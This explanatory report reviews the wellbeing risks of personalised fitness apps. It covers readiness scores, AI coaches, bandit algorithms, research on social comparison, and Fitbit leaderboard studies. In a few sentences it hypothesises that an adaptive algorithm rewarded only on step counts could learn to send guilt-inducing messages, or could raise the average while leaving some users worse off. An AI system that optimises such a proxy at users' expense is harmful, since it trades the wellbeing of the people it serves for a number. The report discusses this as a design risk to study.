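# Wellbeing and harm risks of personalised fitness and health apps

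## What do fitness and health apps personalise, and what can go wrong?

Fitness and health apps use phones and watches to record steps, workouts, sleep, meals and similar information, then use the record to set goals, send reminders and give advice. Many use data from a wearable, which is a smartwatch, wristband or similar device with sensors. In the United States, 41.1% of adults, about 108 million people, used a wearable to manage their health in 2024, up from 30.2% in 2020, according to *National trends in the use of wearables for health management* (Pedroso and Khera, 2026). Daily use was much lower, at 18.5%. In the European Union, 30% of people aged 16 to 74 and 40% of those aged 16 to 24 used a wearable in 2024, according to Eurostat's *Use of Internet of Things by individuals* (2025). These figures leave out people who use an app only on a phone, so the total number of app users is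 probably higher.

Many fitness and health apps try to fit their advice to each user, for example by changing the step goal or the content and timing of messages. These changes can also discourage or upset people, or push them towards a goal that is wrong for them.

### A day with an app

Ruth is an invented user who is 46, works at a desk and walks about 5,000 steps on a normal weekday. Her app is also invented, but each of its features comes from a real product or a published experiment.

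When Ruth wakes up, the app shows a readiness score of 28 out of 100. This is a body score, a single number for the state of her body, in this case how well it has recovered. Google calculates its readiness score from recent sleep, resting heart rate and heart-rate variability (the small differences in time between beats). It compares each with the wearer's own baseline, which takes at least seven nights to build. A score below 30 counts as low, and the app advises rest. The score depends on a formula, though it looks like a measurement, and Google has changed that formula by removing recent activity and adding resting heart rate. It warned existing users that their past scores might change as well.

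At breakfast, an AI coach suggests that Ruth swap her planned run for a walk. An AI coach is a conversational assistant that runs on a language model and draws on the user's own data. Google opened one to paying subscribers in May 2026. Users can tell it about their goals, injuries, equipment and routine. It helps them set weekly targets and makes daily suggestions based on readiness, progress and the weather. A misleading body score can therefore affect the training advice too.

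Garmin's *Auto Goal* sets a daily step goal from the wearer's previous activity, though wearers can choose their own. Ruth's goal today is 6,200 steps. It has gone up because she spent last week on a walking holiday, but she is now returning to her desk.

*A Personalized Exercise Assistant Using Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that personalised prompts to get moving for Fitbit users. Each day it picked a delivery time, 6 a.m. or 3 p.m., and one of six themes, such as planning or the benefits of exercise.

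In the evening Ruth looks at how many steps other people, her comparison targets, took. Comparing herself with someone who walked more is an upward comparison, and with someone who walked less, a downward one. On the weekly leaderboard in Google's app, the targets are the user's own friends, so no algorithm has to pick them. In *Personalization Paradox in Behavior Change Apps*, Zhu, Dallal and colleagues (2021) built an experimental app that did pick the targets. It showed each user four artificial profiles a day, with step counts set a certain percentage above or below the user's own. Both upward and downward comparisons can either motivate or discourage a person.

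### How an app decides what to show

Zhu and colleagues divide personalisation into two steps. The app first builds a user model, its estimate of a person's body, habits or preferences. In the second step, adaptation, it changes a target, message or display to suit that model. A user model can be as simple as an average of last week's steps. The model in Lee and colleagues' trial included age, weight, survey answers, recent walking patterns and reactions to earlier prompts.

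A mismatch is a gap between the user model and the actual person that makes a number, target or message wrong for them. Ruth's goal after her holiday is a mild example. The sensor may have been wrong, or the app may have no place to record something important, such as breastfeeding, which uses a lot of energy. The person may also have changed since the app collected its data. Zhu and colleagues point out that behaviour-change apps cause this last problem whenever they work, because the user changes and the model that guided the adaptation goes out of date. They call this the personalisation paradox.

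Some apps adapt by a fixed rule, while others use a bandit algorithm, which learns by trial and error. The name comes from slot machines, once known as one-armed bandits. A gambler facing a row of them can find out which pays best only by playing them. In the algorithm, each option is an arm, and the reward is the number the algorithm is set to maximise. *Designing digital health interventions with causal inference and multi-armed bandits* (Švihrová, Dei Rossi and colleagues, 2025) describes a repeating cycle in which the algorithm selects an arm, receives a reward, and updates its estimate of what that arm usually yields.

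The algorithm has to balance using the option that looks best against trying the others. If it always uses the current favourite, it may get stuck with a mediocre option that did well early on by luck. Continuing to try the others finds the best option more reliably, but it means giving people options that the algorithm currently rates as worse. So on some days the app may send Ruth a prompt that it rates as unlikely to suit her, in order to collect information.

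In Lee and colleagues' trial, six themes and two delivery times made twelve arms. The reward was the relative change in steps over the 24 hours after a prompt:

reward = (steps after the prompt − usual steps) ÷ usual steps

"Usual steps" came from the month before the study, with separate values for weekdays and weekends. If Ruth usually walks 5,000 steps, the reward is 0.10 when she walks 5,500 after a prompt and −0.10 when she walks 4,500. The researchers retrained the system every week on data from everyone in the group, so a user's prompts depended partly on how other people had responded.

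The choice of reward matters for wellbeing. Suppose a message makes Ruth feel guilty and she goes for a long walk. If the reward is based only on steps, the algorithm counts the message as a success and becomes more likely to send that kind again. Users in the trial could give each prompt a thumbs up or down, and the researchers fed these ratings into the user model, but the reward included only steps. Zhu and colleagues based half the reward on steps and half on the change in how motivated people said they felt, but they did not measure mood.

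Standard bandit algorithms also assume that each arm's average reward stays the same over time. Švihrová and colleagues note that this assumption typically fails in behaviour-change programmes. A cheerful message that works in the first week may annoy users by the sixth.

### Kinds of harm

Some of the widest evidence on users' complaints comes from social media. In *Living well?*, Sheen, Porter and colleagues (2025) collected 58,881 posts on X about five of the highest-earning fitness apps and kept the 13,799 that a word list classed as negative. Software sorted these into topics, and the researchers read 20 representative posts from each. The study can show that a complaint exists but not how common it is, because the researchers selected negative posts, many of which were jokes.

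Distress covers shame, guilt, anxiety and irritation. Shame made one user reluctant to log a takeaway pizza, and others were sick of reminders to record their meals.

Users can lose motivation after missing a target or breaking a streak. One user missed a single day shortly before completing 100 days of food logging, and the counter went back to zero. Comparison-driven discouragement is a fall in motivation, mood or activity that comes from comparing oneself with others.

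Unsafe behaviour includes eating too little and exercising through an injury. One post described a target of minus 700 calories a day, which is easy to spot as wrong because it is impossible. A target that is possible but too low is more worrying, because a person could try to meet it. *A systematic search and review focusing on the influence of health-tracking technologies* describes two studies in which participants followed an app's calorie limit without question. In the interview study *Rationalising a spectrum of problematic exercise*, a man kept up a streak of daily runs on the exercise app Strava despite continuing strain injuries in his leg and ankle.

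Disengagement means using an app less or not at all. It is a harm if the person also gives up the healthy habit or loses support that was helping, but it may not be if they no longer need the app. It is hard to tell why people leave. In Lee and colleagues' trial, 13.5% of the people who received no prompts formally withdrew, compared with about 10.6% of those who received them, so the prompts do not seem to have been the main reason for leaving.

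Finally, a feature can benefit some users at the expense of others. On a leaderboard, nobody can move up without someone else moving down. An algorithm that maximises the total reward across all its users could also leave a few people worse off, if large gains for many outweighed their losses. This would be hard to notice because the average would still rise.

### Three possible causes

Suppose Ruth goes to bed feeling like a failure. The cause might be tracking itself, because she saw that she had walked 4,100 steps, which a basic pedometer would also have shown. It might be comparison, because a friend walked 14,000, and a list of step counts on the office wall could have had the same effect. Or it might be personalisation, because the app gave her a goal, a message or a set of comparison targets that was wrong for her. Personalisation is probably not the cause if the same harm would have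 happened with an app that showed everyone the same thing.

Much of the evidence concerns tracking and comparison. Sheen and colleagues cite Etkin's finding that measuring an activity led people to do more of it but enjoy it less. *The double-edged sword of self-tracking*, a study of cyclists and triathletes, lists effects that earlier researchers identified, including a weaker intuitive sense of one's own body, dependence on the technology and an excessive urge to exercise. None of these effects requires an algorithm that adapts to the user. *Use of Health and Well-Being Technology, Basic Psychological Needs*, which followed people in six European countries, cites research linking missed goals and social comparison to guilt, anxiety and stress, and notifications to stress and annoyance.

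There is less evidence on personalisation, partly because many systems are too early in development to have produced any. *Machine Learning Methods to Personalize Persuasive Strategies in mHealth Interventions*, a review of systems that promote physical activity, includes several that were still designs or pilots. One of these, a goal-setting app for people with osteoarthritis, had no results yet.

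In the trials that do exist, the comparison group determines what can be learned about personalisation. Lee and colleagues randomly assigned 13,463 Fitbit users to four groups: no prompts, prompts picked at random, prompts picked by a fixed rule based on an initial survey, and prompts picked by the bandit algorithm. Comparing random prompts with no prompts measures the effect of being prompted. Comparing the algorithm's prompts with random ones measures the effect of personalisation, because both groups got messages from the same library.

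The researchers analysed data from 7,711 people, 86% of them women. In the first month, people whose prompts an algorithm chose gained 218 more daily steps than people who got random prompts. In the second month, which the researchers had chosen in advance as the main test, the algorithm group was still 210 daily steps ahead of people who got no prompts, but its lead over the random group had shrunk to 147, which could be due to chance. Without the random group, the trial would have shown a lasting gain, and readers could have credited all of it to personalisation. *Effectiveness of a Digital Health Intervention Leveraging Reinforcement Learning*, a 24-week trial with people who had diabetes and symptoms of depression, also included a group that received random messages.

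### What the evidence can show

In a randomised trial, researchers assign people to different versions of an app by chance, so the results can show that a feature caused a difference in what they measured. A one-time survey can show how common something is and what tends to occur with it, but not which came first. In a daily-survey study, the same people answer questions once or several times a day, so the results can show whether someone feels worse than usual on days when, for example, they compare themselves with fitter people.

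In *Wearable Health-Tracking Devices and Adherence to Physical Activity Guidelines Among US Adults*, Goldman, Kortowich and Nagra (2026) analysed data on 6,686 adults from a one-time survey. They found that 48.1% of wearable users met the guideline of 150 minutes of exercise a week, compared with 36.4% of non-users. The devices may have made people more active, or active people may be more likely to buy them. Elevated anxiety was equally common in both groups, at 17.9%, but this does not rule out that wearables make some people anxious. Devices might raise anxiety in some users and lower it in others, or people whom they made anxious might have stopped wearing them more than a year before the survey and so been counted as non-users.

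Daily surveys address a different weakness, which is that standard questionnaires rely on people's memory of their general tendencies. Such recall is prone to error and misses changes from day to day. Zhu and colleagues therefore had people rate their motivation just before and just after they looked at a profile, on 21 days. A daily survey still leaves some doubt about cause, because a bad day at work might make Ruth both walk less and compare herself with others more. Researchers can reduce that doubt by randomising what the app shows each person each day.

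From here on, a harm is "shown by experiment" if researchers randomly assigned people to a feature, or to days with it, and they did worse with it than without it. A harm is "reported by users" if people describe it in interviews, surveys or posts. It is "hypothesised" if it follows from a theory or from how an algorithm works, but nobody has observed it yet. Survey correlations are described as correlations, and any claim about their cause is treated as a hypothesis. The runner's injuries and the lost streak are reported by users, while the algorithm that learns to make people feel guilty because guilt makes them walk more is hypothesised.

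## When does seeing someone fitter discourage a person?

Ruth walks 4,100 steps one day and cannot tell from the number alone whether she has done well, so she looks at what her friends did. Festinger (1954) gave an early and influential account of this behaviour, called social comparison, in *A Theory of Social Comparison Processes*. He proposed that people are driven to evaluate their opinions and abilities, and that with abilities they also want to keep doing better. Noba's textbook chapter *Social Comparison* quotes his phrase for this, "a unidirectional drive upward". *Social Comparison Effects on Academic Self-Concepts* explains that he expected people to compare themselves with others close to their own level because such comparisons are more informative. For example, a club runner learns more from another club runner's time than from an Olympic champion's.

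*Social Comparison in mHealth* (Fallon, Schmidt-Kraepelin and colleagues, 2020) summarises Festinger's theory that people who see a gap between themselves and a better performer act to reduce it. If so, Ruth would go out and exercise. Some people do react like that, but others give up, and later researchers have tried to explain the difference.

### One step count, four reactions

Buunk and Ybema (1997), in *Social comparison and occupational stress*, proposed the identification/contrast model, which researchers have since applied to exercise. A person who identifies with someone else focuses on what they have in common and sees the other's position as one they could reach or fall to, while a person who contrasts themselves with someone else focuses on the difference. People can react in either way to someone doing better or someone doing worse, which makes four cases.

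Suppose Ruth has walked 5,000 steps and sees that a colleague walked 6,500. The colleague also works at a desk but gets off the bus two stops early, and Ruth thinks she could do the same. She feels encouraged because she sees the colleague as a possible future version of herself, which is called upward identification.

A week later, Ruth has missed her goal every day, and she sees the same colleague with the same 6,500 steps. This time she notices only the 1,500 steps between them and decides that she is no good at this. This is upward contrast, which accounts for most of the discouragement people feel when they compare themselves with others.

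Now suppose Ruth sees that a neighbour has walked 3,000 steps. In downward contrast, she notices that she is 2,000 steps ahead and feels pleased. In downward identification, she remembers that the neighbour also walked 5,000 before a busy year at work, and worries that she is heading the same way.

The model predicts how Ruth will feel, but her behaviour is harder to predict. If she is pleased with her lead over the neighbour, she may decide she has done enough and skip her evening walk, but she may go if she is worried about ending up like the neighbour. Arigo, Mogle and Smyth (2021) note in *Relations between social comparisons and physical activity among women in midlife* that negative reactions can also motivate people, so no single kind of reaction is likely to explain who moves more.

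Experiments have also found that people's opinion of themselves and their mood can move in opposite directions. In *Doing worse, but feeling happy*, Groothof, Siero and Buunk (2007) presented 197 people with someone who was doing better or worse. Those who saw someone doing better rated themselves lower but were in a better mood. In a second experiment, with 148 people, self-ratings fell mainly when participants were prompted to compare themselves with the other person, and mood improved mainly when they were prompted to identify with that person. If this carries over to fitness apps, the words around a step count could matter as much as the count. "Anna is 1,500 steps ahead of you" encourages users to compare themselves with Anna, while "Anna was at 5,000 in March" encourages them to identify with her.

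An upward comparison can also lower people's view of themselves without lowering their motivation. *A mindset of competition versus cooperation moderates the impact of social comparison* reports an experiment on visual perception in which people rated themselves lower after an upward comparison than after a downward one, but expected to score higher in the next round. The difference in self-rating was larger when they were in a competitive frame of mind.

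### Comparison in daily life

Arigo, Mogle and Smyth followed 75 women aged 40 to 60 who had at least one risk factor for heart disease, such as high blood pressure or diabetes. Five times a day for ten days, the women reported how many times they had compared themselves with other people in the past few hours and whether those people seemed to be doing better, worse or about the same. A motion sensor on the hip recorded how much they moved in the 30 minutes after each survey.

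The women reported a comparison in 21% of surveys and an upward one in 11%. Each upward comparison beyond a woman's usual number went with 14% less light activity in the next half hour, or about 84 seconds less for someone who would otherwise have moved lightly for ten minutes. Downward comparisons went with the same 14% drop, and comparisons with people who were doing about the same went with a 7% drop. Moderate and vigorous activity, which includes most deliberate exercise, had no significant link with upward comparisons and was lower only after downward ones.

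These are averages, and the relation changed direction from day to day. Depending on the kind of comparison and activity, women moved more after extra comparisons on an estimated 34% to 58% of days. For upward comparisons, the estimate was 42% of days for light activity and 58% for moderate and vigorous activity. The researchers derived these percentages from a statistical model's estimate of how widely the relation varied around its average. They did not classify individual days, and could hardly have done so with only about two usable readings per woman per day.

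The results may not apply directly to fitness apps, because few of the comparisons were about fitness. The women most often compared abilities, such as skills or intelligence, and compared health habits in only 5% of surveys. The study also cannot show that comparing themselves with others made the women move less, since a bad day could cause both.

*Daily social comparisons among women in midlife* (2024) examined mood in what appears to be the same group of women. All four predictions generally held. Women were more likely to feel good after identifying with someone better off or contrasting themselves with someone worse off, and more likely to feel bad after contrasting themselves with someone better off or identifying with someone worse off. It is still uncertain whether the comparison or the mood came first, because a woman who is already in a good mood may find it easier to identify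 with someone successful.

### Comparison on a screen

*Selection of and Response to Physical Activity–Based Social Comparisons* (Arigo and colleagues, 2023) reports three studies, with 112 college students in total, in a setting closer to a fitness app. The studies belong to the same project as Zhu and colleagues' experimental app and cover an initial period in which the students chose whom to compare themselves with. Each day for seven to nine days, a student saw the step totals of two or four other users and picked one profile to read in full. A Fitbit device or phone app counted the student's own steps. In the two larger studies, students also rated their motivation to exercise from 1 to 5 before and after looking.

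Students picked someone with more steps on 75% of days in a five-person pilot, 54% in the second study and 57% in the third. Their motivation rose very slightly on average after they looked, by 0.10 points in the second study and 0.08 in the third.

In the second study, with 53 students, motivation barely changed when students chose someone 10% ahead of them (−0.01), and it rose by about 0.2 when they chose someone 30% or 40% ahead. This gives little support to the idea that people who are only a little fitter are the most inspiring, which many researchers expect because that level seems within reach. The differences are small and uncertain, and the students' choices may not have caused them. A student who woke up full of energy may have picked the most active person and would have walked further whoever they picked.

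One part of the second study avoids this problem. Each day the website randomly showed the student four profiles with step counts that were all above the student's own, all below it, or two of each. Students took about as many steps on days when they saw only more active people (6,556) as on days when they saw only less active people (6,573). They took about 540 fewer steps on the mixed days, though this result was borderline. Because every day included some comparison, the study cannot show whether the students would have walked more with none.

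The third study put 54 students into small rankings, some with very large gaps. Students took about the same number of steps whether they chose someone above or below them. The two larger studies also had different results on whether motivation leads to walking. In the second, students walked more on days when the profile had left them more motivated than usual. The third found no significant link, and its estimate was slightly negative. A feature that raises motivation ratings may therefore not make anyone more active.

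Arigo, Bercovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized and adaptive physical activity-based social comparison opportunities for women*, tested the identification/contrast model in real time. For seven days, 88 women with an average age of 51.6 wore activity monitors, looked at one profile a day and reported their reactions. They were interviewed afterwards. The results supported the model for comparisons with more active people, but reactions to less active people were more complicated. In the interviews, women described benefits of feeling a bond with the person in the profile. A woman who sees someone struggling may feel sympathy or companionship, and neither fits neatly into the two reactions the model describes, relief and worry.

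The profiles probably came from a web tool for women of this age, described in *Development and Initial Testing* (Arigo, Lobo and colleagues, 2022). The user chooses to see a highly active, moderately active or not-so-active peer. The tool then shows a fictitious peer whose activity is set at 130%, 95–105% or 68%, respectively, of the user's own activity the day before. It matches the first peer of the day to the user's age and ethnic background. It also describes the peer's favourite exercise, biggest obstacle, job and family duties, which gives the user more to identify with than a name and an activity level.

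### Who seems similar enough?

Comparing themselves with someone who is doing better tends to motivate people when that person's success looks attainable and to discourage them when it does not, according to research summarised in *Social comparison threat and coping*. Interviews in *Designing physical activity interventions for women aged 50+* with women who had watched videos about active women of their age fit this pattern. Women who were about as active as those in the videos found them reassuring and easy to relate to. Some less active women made firmer plans for themselves. Another woman found the people in the videos impressive but unrealistic.

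In an online experiment, Fallon and colleagues separated similarity in performance from similarity in age and gender. They analysed data from 243 adults, who each saw one of four ten-person leaderboards, chosen at random, that placed them fifth. The top person had either 10% or 80% more steps than the participant, which for Ruth's usual 5,000 steps would mean 5,500 or 9,000. The other people were either of the participant's gender and within five years of their age, or of the other gender and at least ten years older or younger.

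The researchers then measured two kinds of envy. Benign envy is a wish to rise to the other person's level, and malicious envy is hostility towards them and a wish to see them fall. Participants who thought the others' step counts were similar to their own felt more able to reach those counts. Those who felt more able reported more benign envy and less malicious envy. Similarity in age and gender was associated with more of both kinds of envy. This may be because a woman of Ruth's age who walks further is a more relevant comparison for Ruth than a man of 25. Seeing her may give Ruth more reason to believe she could walk that far, but also make her more aware that she hasn't.

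Participants with more benign envy were more likely to raise their step goal, while malicious envy made no detectable difference. However, the researchers found no significant effect along the whole path from similar step counts, through perceived control and benign envy, to a higher goal.

The experiment is also weaker evidence about cause than its random assignment suggests. Fallon and colleagues based their main analysis on how similar the others seemed to each participant, rather than on which leaderboard the participant had seen. A confident person may see others as more similar and also feel less hostile, whatever the leaderboard looks like. The researchers measured participants' goals but not their walking, so the experiment can't show whether those who aimed higher walked any further.

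### Improving and maintaining

Seeing someone healthier may discourage people who are happy with their own health, even when the other person's level seems attainable. In *The role of comparison processes in maintenance goals*, Ecker, Diel and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 402 adults to name aspects of their health either to improve or to maintain. Everyone then imagined one neighbour who was healthier than them and one who was less healthy. The researchers made the neighbours ordinary people so that their level of health would seem within reach.

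People who wanted to improve their health were more motivated after thinking about the healthier neighbour, while those who wanted to maintain it were more motivated after thinking about the less healthy one. The researchers argue that people look after what they value, and that thinking about the healthier neighbour made them value their own health less. On a seven-point scale, participants rated how much they appreciated their health at 4.02 after thinking about the healthier neighbour and 5.47 after the less healthy one.

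In a second study, 210 people who wanted to maintain their health imagined either neighbours or other versions of themselves. The healthier neighbour again motivated them slightly less than the unhealthy one, but a healthier version of themselves motivated them more than a less healthy one. The five studies, with 2,435 participants in total, found the same pattern for romantic relationships and a game about looking after a house.

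If this applies to fitness apps, the same friend could encourage Ruth at first and discourage her later. While she is working up from 5,000 steps to 7,000, a friend who walks 9,000 gives her something to aim for. Once she has reached 7,000 and only wants to stay there, the friend's total may make her achievement look small. This remains a hypothesis, because the two health studies used imagined scenarios and measured motivation, not exercise. They also had no neutral scenario, so the less healthy neighbour may have raised people's motivation without the healthier one lowering it.

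### Are some people "upward comparers"?

If each person reacted to comparison in a fixed way, an app could measure that reaction once and then choose suitable comparison targets. Researchers can test this by splitting the variation in measured reactions into differences between people and changes within the same person. If reactions were fixed, nearly all the variation would be between people.

In the 2021 study of 75 women, differences between the women accounted for only 11% of the variation in upward comparisons and 7% of the variation in downward ones. These figures probably understate how stable people are, because the remaining variation includes measurement error, and anything people report in only one survey out of ten will look erratic. Still, such low figures make it unlikely that people have a fixed tendency to compare upward or downward.

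In the 2023 studies, some students regularly spent longer than others reading profiles. Differences between students accounted for more than half of the variation in reading time, but only 18% of the variation in how their motivation changed in the second study and 4% in the third. Even a student who regularly read profiles closely could be encouraged one day and discouraged the next.

*Social comparison target selections as health information preferences* (Lapitan, 2025), a master's thesis, analysed data from 88 women in midlife who used a tool for promoting physical activity. The women's satisfaction with their steps on one day also predicted whom they chose to look at the next. Differences between women accounted for less than 64% of the variation in their choices, so personal taste and daily circumstances may both have played a part.

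People have lasting differences in how they like to compare themselves with others. In *Using a Mobile Social Networking App to Promote Physical Activity*, an interview study, most users said they liked to compare themselves with more active people because it made them want to learn from those people and beat them. Others found this demotivating, especially when they could not keep up, and preferred to look at people who did less. *To Each Their Own* (Lim, 2025), a work experiment with 793 people, found that 15% preferred not to see information about their peers before a task because it stressed them, and that seeing it did not make this group more productive.

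So an app might reasonably learn that a user dislikes comparisons and stop showing them. There is much less basis for labelling someone an upward comparer and showing them fitter people every day.

### What surveys and meta-analyses add

Cai and Li (2024), in *Exercise or lie down?*, surveyed 1,452 fitness-app users in China. People who used the apps more made more upward comparisons, and those who made more upward comparisons were more satisfied with their lives. Cai and Li conclude that upward comparison raises wellbeing in people with high self-control and lowers it in people with low self-control. Their figures don't support the claim about low self-control, because the link in that group was weaker (0.18 compared with 0.43) but still positive. They also measured self-control with a single question, whether the respondent would prefer a discount coupon for a fitness app or a food app,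 which may mostly show who likes fitness apps.

This was a one-time survey, so happiness may have come first and made people mind comparison less, or good health may explain both. Cai and Li also recruited from online groups of fitness enthusiasts, which are unlikely to include people who gave up on apps because of comparison.

Their calculation of an indirect effect does not solve this problem. They multiplied the link between app use and comparison (0.528) by the link between comparison and wellbeing (0.369) and interpreted the result, 0.195, as the part of the apps' effect that works through comparison. The calculation assumes that app use comes first, comparison second and wellbeing third, so it cannot test that order.

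Research on social media in general points the other way. *“Looking up” linked to feeling down* (Lei, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a meta-analysis, combined results from 54 samples with 36,583 people. People who made more upward comparisons had worse psychological health, with an average correlation of 0.33 on a scale where 0 means no link and 1 a perfect one. The link was strongest for feelings such as envy, loneliness and dissatisfaction with one's body (0.44), and weaker for depression (0.31) and low self-esteem (0.26). These are also correlations, and participants were mostly looking at posts about other people's lives, not at step counts.

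The way researchers measure comparison may explain part of the disagreement. *The Development and Validation of Measurement Scales of Upward State Social Comparison* points out that most studies do not separate people who look for similarities with someone better off from people who look for differences. A questionnaire that asks only how often someone looks at fitter people gives Ruth the same score whether her colleague's 6,500 steps encouraged or upset her.

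*Meta-analysis of randomised controlled trials examining social comparison* (Hoppen, Cuno and colleagues, 2025) combined 79 trials with more than 1.3 million participants, covering areas such as health, performance and climate-friendly behaviour. It found that comparison with others changed people's behaviour in the desired direction, but only slightly.

Even that small effect is disputed. Studies with positive results are more likely to be published, which can make a treatment look better than it is. Bartoš and colleagues, in *Adjusting for Publication Bias Reveals Evidence Against Social Comparison*, reanalysed the same trials with a different correction for this bias and concluded that the evidence was against any effect. Hoppen and colleagues replied in *On the role of different publication bias adjustment methods in meta-analysis*, and the two groups disagree about which correction to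 use. An average close to zero could mean that comparison does very little to anyone, or that it helps some people about as much as it hinders others.

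## Who gains and who loses from fitness leaderboards?

A fitness leaderboard ranks people by how much they have exercised. *Health Wearables, Gamification, and Healthful Activity* (Hydari, Adjerid and Striegel, 2022) describes Fitbit's. When one user accepts another's invitation, each appears on the other's leaderboard, which ranks people by their total steps over the past seven days. Users can also send each other messages, cheers and taunts.

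Every user has their own leaderboard, so the same step count can rank differently from one leaderboard to another. Suppose Ruth walks 35,000 steps in a week, her colleague Anna walks 45,500 and her neighbour walks 21,000. Ruth is connected to both, but they are not connected to each other. Ruth is second on her own leaderboard and first on her neighbour's, which shows only the two of them.

Ruth can also drop in the ranking after a good day. If she walked 12,000 steps last Saturday and walks 8,000 this Saturday, her rolling seven-day total falls by 4,000 because last Saturday's steps no longer count.

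The usual worry is that leaderboards discourage the least active users, who spend most of their time near the bottom. Hydari and colleagues cite Rogers and Feller, who found that seeing outstanding work by peers can convince people that they will never be as good. In *Addressing barriers to physical activity among women*, a study that paired 12 women on Fitbit leaderboards, three said their partner's activity intimidated them. The researchers had based the pairs partly on the women's own estimates of their activity, but three women said the Fitbit showed that their estimates had been far off.

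People near the bottom of a leaderboard may not be the worst off, though. *Associations between leaderboard usage in physical activity apps and perceived stress* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Yang and Koenigstorfer in which people near the top or bottom had stronger intentions to exercise than people in the middle.

How an app describes the leader may also matter. Colusso, Hsieh and Munson (2016), in *Designing Closeness to Increase Gamers' Performance*, had 425 people play a simple online game with a score to beat. Players averaged 16.5 points when told the score belonged to a "similar player", compared with 11.2 when told it belonged to the "leader". Only experienced gamers benefited from the "similar player" label, so it may do little for the beginners a distant leader is most likely to discourage.

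Very active users could lose motivation for a different reason. Someone who always comes first has nobody to chase and may decide that other people manage well on less exercise. Hydari and colleagues compare this to a campaign that tried to save electricity by telling households how much their neighbours used. Households that had been using less than their neighbours started using more.

### The Fitbit study

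Hydari and colleagues followed 516 undergraduates at a US university from October 2015 to September 2017. They offered the students Fitbit wristbands and paid them $20 if they wore the bands at least 40% of the time and uploaded their data regularly. About half joined a leaderboard during the study, which had two or three other active members on average.

The students chose whether to join, so those who joined may have differed from those who did not. To address this, the researchers used difference-in-differences, a method that compares how much two groups changed over the same period. In an invented example, students who join a leaderboard go from 10,000 steps a day to 10,600, while students who don't join go from 10,000 to 10,230. The leaderboard's estimated effect is the difference between the two changes, 600 − 230 = 370 steps a day.

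This removes the effect of lasting differences between students and of events that affect everyone, such as exams, but not of a burst of motivation that makes someone join a leaderboard and walk more in the same week. The researchers therefore allowed for each student's own upward or downward trend and ran several checks. When they pretended students had joined a month earlier than they did, they found no gain (−4 steps). Leaderboards on which nobody else was active had no detectable effect, and joining a leaderboard did not lead students to wear the wristband more.

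Joining a leaderboard raised activity by an estimated 370 steps a day on average, or 3.5%, though a true effect of 40 or 700 steps would also fit the data. The check with the false joining date is even less precise, with a margin of error of about 500 steps either way, so a burst of motivation could still explain some of the gain. Hydari and colleagues acknowledge that only a large randomised trial could settle this.

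The researchers then divided the students by how active they had been before joining. The last column below shows the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well, calculated from the paper's standard errors.

| Activity before joining | Students | Change in steps per day | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least active quarter (about 8,000 steps) | 129 | +1,365 | +390 to +2,340 |
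| Middle half | 258 | +859 | +440 to +1,280 |
| Most active quarter (about 13,000 steps) | 129 | −631 | −1,200 to −60 |

The least active students gained the most and the most active lost, which is the reverse of the usual worry. Both changes lasted at least ten weeks. The three estimates don't average out to 370 because the researchers analysed each group separately.

Shameli, Althoff and colleagues (2017), in *How Gamification Affects Physical Activity*, analysed nearly 2,500 walking competitions in an app and also found large gains among people who had been fairly inactive. The average user was 23% more active, but that figure covers only the days of the competition, when people may make a special effort.

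The Fitbit results need some caution. Hydari and colleagues call the least active quarter "sedentary", but these students walked about 3,000 more steps a day than Ruth does. The students also chose to join and agreed to each connection, so people who expected to hate being ranked could stay away. The results may therefore not apply to a workplace that puts all its staff on one list.

Chance may also explain part of the pattern. If researchers sort people by step count, the top group will include some people who were unusually active at the time, and the bottom group will include some who were unusually inactive. The top group's average will therefore tend to fall later and the bottom group's will tend to rise, with or without a leaderboard. Comparing them with students who did not join corrects for this only if the effect is the same for joiners and non-joiners, and Hydari and colleagues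 do not discuss the problem in the main text. Chance is unlikely to explain the whole pattern, because the middle half also gained.

### Why group size may matter

Hydari and colleagues suggest that a leaderboard changes people's idea of how much exercise is normal. A student who walks 8,000 steps a day will usually see that their friends walk more, while a student who walks 13,000 will usually see that their friends walk less. Friends who walk more are also in a better position to tease someone about a lazy week.

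The results for leaderboards of different sizes fit this explanation. For the most active students, when they had not come first the week before, the researchers' estimates work out as:

change in daily steps = −1,216 + 209 × number of other active members

Very active students lost 798 steps on leaderboards with two other members and gained 38 on those with six. A larger leaderboard is more likely to include someone who can keep up with a very active student. Most were too small for that, which may be why very active students lost steps on average.

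The least active students gained an estimated 1,016 steps, plus 215 for each other active member of their leaderboard, even when they had not come first. One other active member was enough for a gain of about 1,200 steps. In a separate calculation, the least active students' gains stopped growing at about five other members, compared with about 11 for the most active students. Hydari and colleagues think less active people may get lost in a big group, where nobody notices whether they walked.

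The researchers also tried to separate the effect of competition from a leaderboard's other effects. The least active students gained 534 steps when the people directly above and below them were too far ahead or behind to swap places with them, which suggests that they didn't need a close contest to benefit. The most active students lost about 1,000 steps on leaderboards without much competition, but almost none when they kept losing and regaining first place. The result for the most active students is less certain because the difference was only borderline.

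Students in both groups also walked more in the week after coming first, by 746 steps a day among the least active and 522 among the most active. Hydari and colleagues take this as a sign that winning motivates people. However, someone having an active month is likely to come first one week and walk a lot the next, even if they never look at the ranking.

These results don't show how the students felt. The researchers asked about anxiety and depression in surveys, but the outcome they analysed was steps. This gap matters especially for the least active group, who had reported more anxiety and depression before joining. A student might walk 1,365 more steps because she enjoys keeping up with her friends, or because she is ashamed of being last.

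### How an average can hide a loss

Suppose that half of an app's users gain 1,300 steps a day from a leaderboard and the other half lose 630. These are rounded figures for the least and most active students in the Fitbit study, but the half-and-half split is invented. The average change is:

(1,300 − 630) ÷ 2 = +335 steps

A company that looked only at the average would conclude that its leaderboard worked, even though it made half its users walk less. The average would still be slightly positive, at about +13 steps, if a third of users walked more and two-thirds walked less. A bandit algorithm rewarded for average steps could make the same mistake and show everyone the leaderboard, though this harm is hypothesised.

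The harm from a drop in activity also depends on who is affected. The most active students in the Fitbit study still walked more than 12,000 steps a day after their loss, so the drop probably did little damage to their health. If the inactive half had lost 630 steps and the active half had gained 1,300, the average would have been the same, but the people who most needed exercise would have got less of it.

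### Comparing teams with the middle or the top

An app can show users how they compare with a percentile of all participants instead of ranking them against their friends. It might use the 50th percentile, which is the middle, or the 75th, which only a quarter of participants exceed. If distant targets discourage people, users shown the 75th percentile should do worse than those shown the 50th.

In *A Randomized Trial of Social Comparison Feedback and Financial Incentives*, Patel, Volpp and colleagues (2016) told 286 adults in Philadelphia each week for 26 weeks how their team's performance compared with either the 50th or the 75th percentile. Some teams also took part in a weekly cash lottery for the first 13 weeks. The researchers measured the share of days in those 13 weeks on which people reached 7,000 steps.

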